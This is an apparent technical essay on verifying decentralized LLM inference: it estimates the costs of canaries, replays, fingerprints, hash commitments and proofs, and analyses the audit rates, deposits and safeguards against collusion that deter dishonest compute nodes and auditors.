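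A few attested machines could still serve as checkers by preparing reference activations for canaries or replaying requests from other nodes. Merbaum and colleagues also suggest that a protected GPU could pass most of its matrix products to faster untrusted GPUs and verify the results. The client would then need to trust only the protected GPU.

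## What the checks cost and how much checking is enough

Published overheads for these checks were measured on different models and machines, so they are hard to compare. Calculating each check's overhead for the same request gives a fairer comparison and shows how often a client can practically check.

### Six checks on one request

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, split into five stages, whose layers output 8,192 numbers per token. A client sends an 800-token prompt and gets a 200-token answer, or 1,000 tokens in all. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so one forward pass takes

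2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 trillion operations.

Attention adds one or two percent. At 16 bits per number, each boundary activation takes up 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 16.4 MB, and the five together take up 82 MB. The nodes do this work whether or not anyone checks it, and checking adds more.

If 2% of requests are canaries, the client sends one for every 49 real requests. The nodes perform 140 trillion operations on each canary, and the trusted machine performs as many to compute the reference. Together, this averages 5.7 trillion operations and 1.7 MB of saved activations per real request.

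Sending each request to a second set of nodes takes another 140 trillion operations. A replay by prefill takes the same number but less time. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second finishes the replay in 2.8 seconds, while nodes that read their weights at 2 TB per second and serve no other requests need at least 14 seconds to decode the answer. The replay can take from about 5% to more than half of the original GPU time, depending on how busy the nodes are.

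Fingerprints save data rather than computation. A random projection that keeps eight numbers per token shrinks the 82 MB to 80 KB and takes about 0.7 billion operations. Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC fingerprints would take up about 10 KB. But a checker still has to replay the request to get a reference for comparison, unless the request is a canary.

For hash commitments, eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) lists SHA-256 at 2.05 processor cycles per byte on long messages. Hashing all 82 MB therefore takes about 168 million cycles, or 0.14 seconds on one core at the test machine's listed speed of 1.2 GHz. If five nodes split the work, each takes 0.03 seconds.

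FlashProve is the best guide to the resources proofs need, although its test model uses only 17 billion parameters per token. If its ratio of proving time to prefill time held here, one proof would take as much GPU time as 72 to 94 forward passes. The table uses this rough estimate and FlashProve's proof size and timings.

| Check | Extra computation per real request | Extra data | Extra delay | What a pass establishes |
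|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries, 2% of requests | 5.7 trillion operations (4%) | 1.7 MB stored and 1.7 MB received | None for real requests | The nodes computed the canaries correctly |
| A second copy of every request | 140 trillion operations (100%) | 82 MB received | The wait for the slower node at each stage | Two nodes agree |
| Replay of every request | 140 trillion operations (100%) | 82 MB stored and sent to the checker | About 3 seconds of computing after the answer | Each stage's output is close to the checker's |
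| Fingerprints of every request | 0.7 billion operations, plus a replay | 80 KB | The same as for replay | The compressed outputs are close to the checker's |
| Hash commitments alone | 168 million processor cycles | 160 bytes | About 0.03 seconds per node | The nodes cannot change their records later |
| Proof of execution | The GPU time of 72 to 94 forward passes | At least 19 MB | More than a minute | The agreed whole-number model gives this output |

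The data column includes each boundary activation once. A client that passes activations between nodes, as in the basic version of Petals, also has to send as much as it receives. On a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, sending 82 MB takes 33 seconds, far longer than the replay.

### Which part of a commitment is expensive

A hash takes so little work that "commitments are expensive" is usually a complaint about something else. The complaint could refer to any of these costs:

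- Hashing the boundary activations takes a fraction of a second. If the nodes also commit to the output of every layer, and the model has 80 layers like the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they have to hash 1.3 GB. This takes one core about 2.2 seconds.
- Storing the activations takes far more space than storing the hashes. A client with 1,000 requests a day that keeps every boundary activation for a week needs about 570 GB. The hashes for the same requests take up about 1 MB.
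- Replaying the committed computation takes 140 trillion operations per request.
- Proving it takes many times more than replaying it.

Random audits reduce computation more than storage. A client that replays 2% of requests performs 2.8 trillion operations per request, averaged over all requests. But if it chooses which requests to replay after the answers arrive, somebody has to store the activations for every request. A commitment lets the nodes store them while the client keeps only the 160 bytes of hashes.

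A node can delete its activations only if it can reproduce them bit for bit. Otherwise, the array it recomputes for an audit will differ slightly from the original, and the hash will not match. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem with deterministic inference. An auditor downloads the request and the operator's signed receipt, reruns the request with the same software, driver and random seed, and compares the SHA-256 hash of the output with the one in the receipt. Nobody has to store activations, but the auditor still has to run the model.

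### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a node can gain g by cheating on a request, for example by saving electricity. The client audits a fraction p of requests, an audit detects cheating with probability d, and a node that is caught loses L. Cheating then changes the node's expected profit by g − pdL. A node that cares only about profit has no reason to cheat if

p × d × L ≥ g.

For example, suppose a node saves 0.4 cents by skipping a request and has $2 to lose. If audits detect 90% of skipped requests, the client has to audit at least 0.4 / (0.9 × 200) = 0.22% of requests, or one in 450. If the node had $20 to lose, one in 4,500 would be enough.

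The same condition applies to canaries, with the canary share c in place of p, as long as the node cannot recognise them. If the node recognises 90% of canaries and cheats only on requests that look real, the chance that a request it cheats on is a canary falls from 2% to about 0.2%, so the possible loss has to be ten times as large to meet the condition.

More audits don't help if d is zero. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) argues that honesty is hardest to enforce in networks that audit samples of output, as inference networks do, because a cheap substitute's output may look like honest work. It recommends that these networks improve their detection methods first.

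### The Open Inference Market

Many networks get the L in the deterrence condition by asking nodes for a deposit, which excludes people who have a graphics card but no spare money. The Open Inference Market, a protocol that Lin and Zhang proposed in October 2026, uses the node's unpaid earnings as the deposit. The network holds each payment for a confirmation period of W days, and if an audit catches a node cheating, the node loses everything it is owed.

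Suppose the node completes λ jobs a day for a fee r each. Once it has worked for longer than W days, it always has rλW in unpaid earnings. If cheating gains a fraction γ of the fee, the condition becomes p × d × rλW ≥ γr, so the number of audits per day must satisfy

pλ ≥ γ / (dW).

The minimum number of audits per node per day doesn't depend on how many jobs the node runs, because a busier node has more work to audit but also proportionally more to lose. With γ = 1, d = 90% and a seven-day period, the minimum is 0.16 audits per node per day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, to about 0.32, or roughly one replay every three days. At that rate, a node with 200 jobs a day has one job in 630 audited, and a node with 20,000 has one in 63,000.

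New nodes have no unpaid earnings to lose, so the network audits them much more often. With the same values, it always audits the first two jobs, but audits the tenth about 22% of the time and the hundredth about 2% of the time. A new node that handles 200 jobs a day needs about 16 replays before it reaches the normal audit rate, and one that handles 20,000 needs about 26. The first job also requires a deposit of 11% of one fee, because a 90% chance of losing a single fee doesn't quite outweigh a gain of the same size.

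Lin and Zhang consider γ = 1 cautious because, if honest work is profitable, the cost that a cheat saves must be lower than the fee. But by their own figures, honest work isn't always profitable on BeeNet, the live network that works in a similar way. BeeNet pays a GPU owner about 5.6 cents per million output tokens. With a 350-watt card and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens costs 7.8 cents when the card handles one request at a time, 1.9 cents at 400 tokens per second and 0.5 cents at 1,600. At the slowest speed, an honest owner loses money and γ can be as high as 1.4. At the two faster speeds, electricity takes up 34% and 9% of the fee.

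The formula also assumes that honest and dishonest nodes complete the same number of jobs. If demand exceeds the network's capacity, a node that skips work can take on extra jobs, and the fees from these could be much more than the electricity savings. In that case γ = 1 might not be cautious.

BeeNet provides little evidence that the audits work. Its operator, which has an interest in the result, published the descriptions of its seven-day confirmation period and replay audits. Lin and Zhang could not verify BeeNet's internal workings. All 32 requests they sent succeeded. Sixteen, split between two models, used greedy decoding, and each model produced the same text every time. But every request ran in a group labelled as having RTX 4090 cards, and there were too few requests to estimate a false-alarm rate.

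### How false alarms limit the audit rate

Audits also take money from honest nodes whenever they raise a false alarm. If E is the node's unpaid earnings and f is the false-alarm rate, an honest node loses pfE per job on average. Deterrence requires pE to be at least γr/d. At that minimum, the honest node's loss is γrf/d per job, or a fraction γf/d of its fee. If honest nodes will tolerate losing a fraction ε of their income, the network can work only if

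f / d ≤ ε / γ.

With ε = 1%, γ = 1 and d = 90%, f can be at most 0.9%. If f is 0.1%, the highest acceptable audit rate is nine times the lowest. If f is 1%, no audit rate both deters cheating and keeps honest nodes' losses within 1%. A longer confirmation period doesn't help, because it increases what honest nodes lose to false alarms as much as what dishonest nodes lose when caught.

Some of the published checks would find this standard hard to meet. VeriLLM reports a false-alarm rate of 1.9% and a detection rate of 99.85%, so f/d is about 1.9%, and honest nodes would have to accept losing nearly 2% of their income when γ = 1. SVIP's false-alarm rate is worse, at up to 3%. But with abstentions and appeals, honest nodes could lose money less often than the check flags them.

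The ratio also differs for each way of cheating. If running a model at lower precision saves 15% of the fee and the audit catches it only 10% of the time, the limit on f is 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67%, which is stricter than the limit for a node that skips all its work.

To meet this limit, a network that splits a model across several nodes needs to identify which node caused a failure. If it penalises all five nodes in a five-stage split, a false alarm at any stage takes money from all of them. If errors are independent, each stage's false-alarm rate then has to be about five times lower than it would if the network penalised only the node it identified.

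### Penalties that shrink

In Lin and Zhang's scheme, a worker loses everything it is owed after one confirmed cheat. Other networks take only part of a deposit each time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that taking only part of the deposit can weaken deterrence over time in networks that use restaking, where a node's deposit is cryptocurrency it has already pledged to secure another system.

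Suppose a node deposits $1,000, the network audits 1% of requests with a perfect check, and each detection takes 20% of the remaining deposit. The expected penalty for cheating on one request starts at $2. If the node also gains $2 by cheating, it breaks even on average. After one detection, the deposit falls to $800 and the expected penalty to $1.60. After three detections, they fall to $512 and $1.02. The gain is still $2, so from the first detection onward the node profits on average from each further cheat.

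To make constant cheating unprofitable, the starting deposit S must satisfy

pαS ≥ g (1 + δpα / (1 − δ)),

where α is the fraction taken at each detection and δ measures how much the node values the next round compared with this one. Shang and colleagues take a round to be one day. They estimate δ at 0.92 to 0.98, mainly from how often operators leave EigenLayer, a large restaking network. In the example, with δ = 0.95, the deposit has to be only 3.8% larger than the simple condition requires.

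The extra deposit rises quickly for patient nodes. If the node answered 200 requests a day and each request counted as its own round, a daily value of 0.95 would equal about 0.9997 per request. The same formula would then require a deposit nearly nine times as large as the simple condition requires.

Shang and colleagues calculate that cheating could add 1.5% to 8% to an honest node's income under the published rules of EigenAI, VeriLLM and a third system, Sertn. These figures look too high. For Sertn, they list an audit rate of 0.5%, a 10% penalty, and savings of 15% to 25% of the fee. With δ = 0.95, their formula then gives a profit of 0.14% to 0.24%, about a tenth of the 1.5% to 2.5% they report. The formula also assumes that the deposit only just meets the simple condition, yet they put typical deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee, which would be more than enough to remove the profit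 from cheating on Sertn.

Taking the whole deposit after one detection also closes the gap. In their simulations, it left every kind of strategic cheat far worse off than an honest node. But an honest node would then lose its whole deposit to a single false alarm, so they propose using the node's history instead. Their system audits a node more often after suspicious signs, such as unusual delays or disagreement with other nodes, and takes a larger share of the deposit from nodes with a bad record. After a node asks to leave, its deposit stays at risk for 200 days, but the amount at risk falls steadily.

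In the simulations, this system didn't make all cheating unprofitable. With a basic penalty of 20%, nodes that cheated and then left lost about 1% on average compared with honest nodes, but the most profitable strategy of steady cheating still gained about 3%. Raising the basic penalty to 30% reduced this gain to zero. The main calculations assume perfect audits by honest auditors.

### Saboteurs

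A saboteur's gain comes from outside the network and can be far larger than anything the network could take away. At BeeNet's prices, a node that generates 200,000 tokens a day has about 8 cents in unpaid earnings after a week. If someone offered the node's operator $1,000 to alter one answer, the risk of losing those 8 cents wouldn't deter the operator, even if the network audited every request.

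Low audit rates also do little to limit the damage. At 0.32 audits per day and a detection rate of 90%, a saboteur that alters every answer works for an average of 3.5 days before an audit catches it. Auditing at this rate takes up little of a busy network's work, but it lets the saboteur alter about 70,000 answers at 20,000 jobs a day, compared with about 700 at 200 jobs a day.

A client that fears sabotage should check its important answers before it acts on them. If 20 of its 1,000 daily requests could cause serious harm, replaying those 20 takes as much computation as auditing a random 2%. If a replay detects a wrong answer with probability d, this raises the chance of detecting a wrong important answer from 0.02 × d to d. The client can add a few random audits to deter nodes from skimping on computation for the other 980.

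### New identities

An unpaid volunteer with a free identity has almost nothing to lose, so L is close to zero. L would also be close to zero in a paid network if new nodes received as much trust as old ones, because a node could cheat until it was caught and then return under a new key. Lin and Zhang's frequent audits of newcomers make this kind of cheating unprofitable.

The defence adds replays that someone has to carry out. A thousand new identities with 200 jobs a day each would need about 16,000 replays, as many as a thousand established nodes require in 50 days. An attacker who only wants to waste the auditors' time could submit rubbish for each identity's first job. The attacker would lose at most the deposit of 11% of one fee, while the network would have to run the job again. A larger deposit would discourage this, but also put off the honest newcomers the system was designed to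 admit.

Shang and colleagues give a formula for how much suspicion to apply to newcomers so that a node with a bad record gains nothing by starting again under a new identity. The published formula sets suspicion higher when registration is more expensive, although a high fee should itself discourage new identities. The inequality in their stated result is also the reverse of the one their proof implies, so network operators should not rely on the formula.

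### Auditors who skip their work

An auditor can cheat too, by approving a result without rerunning it. This becomes more tempting as nodes cheat less often. Suppose an auditor earns nothing for approving honest results, and its reward for catching a false one equals the cost of rerunning 100 results. Even if its check is never wrong, auditing is profitable only when more than 1% of results are false. Below that rate, auditors earn more by approving everything, and then cheating becomes profitable for nodes again.

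Blockchain researchers have studied this problem in rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and rely on validators to object to false results. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) prove in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* that without outside parties, there is no stable outcome in which everyone follows a fixed strategy. At best, the participants settle into checking and cheating with certain probabilities, so some false results can get through. They also find that adding validators can make failure more likely, and that the smallest workable number is best.

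A network can avoid this by making auditors prove that they did the work, even when the peer computed the result honestly. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing rollup validators by picking one at random, which must compute the result itself and respond correctly within a time limit or pay a penalty. An inference network could similarly require each auditor to commit to its own activations, as VeriLLM's verifiers do, instead of answering only yes or no.

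The client can also send auditors a few canaries, which are records it knows to be false. The deterrence condition applies here too. If an auditor would lose the value of 1,000 replays for approving a false record, planting one in every thousand records is enough to make skipping replays unprofitable. The planted records have to look like real ones. VeriLLM (Wang et al.) goes further and tries to keep nodes from telling whether a job is live inference or verification. A replay can resemble the prefill of a long prompt, but not token-by-token decoding.

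### Collusion between nodes and auditors

Lin and Zhang's calculation assumes that auditors don't collude with the nodes they check. If 30% of auditors approve everything a dishonest partner submits, and the network assigns auditors at random, the effective detection rate falls by 30%. The network can make up for this by running 43% more audits.

Bribery is a greater threat, because a node can wait until it knows who its auditor is. A node about to lose an amount L would pay up to L for a false approval. To make refusing the bribe worthwhile, the auditor's expected loss from accepting it must be at least L. If a second auditor rechecks one approval in ten, the first must have at least 10L at stake.

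Shang and colleagues suggest giving each case to a group of auditors that includes at least one honest member. If five auditors are drawn at random from a large pool in which 30% collude, all five will be dishonest about 0.2% of the time. Five replays per audit would still come to only 1.6 replays per node per day at Lin and Zhang's audit rate. But the group would include at least one dishonest auditor 83% of the time, and if a single objection were enough for a penalty, that auditor could get an honest node penalized. An objection should therefore only open a dispute, and the node should lose its earnings only if a further check confirms the fault.
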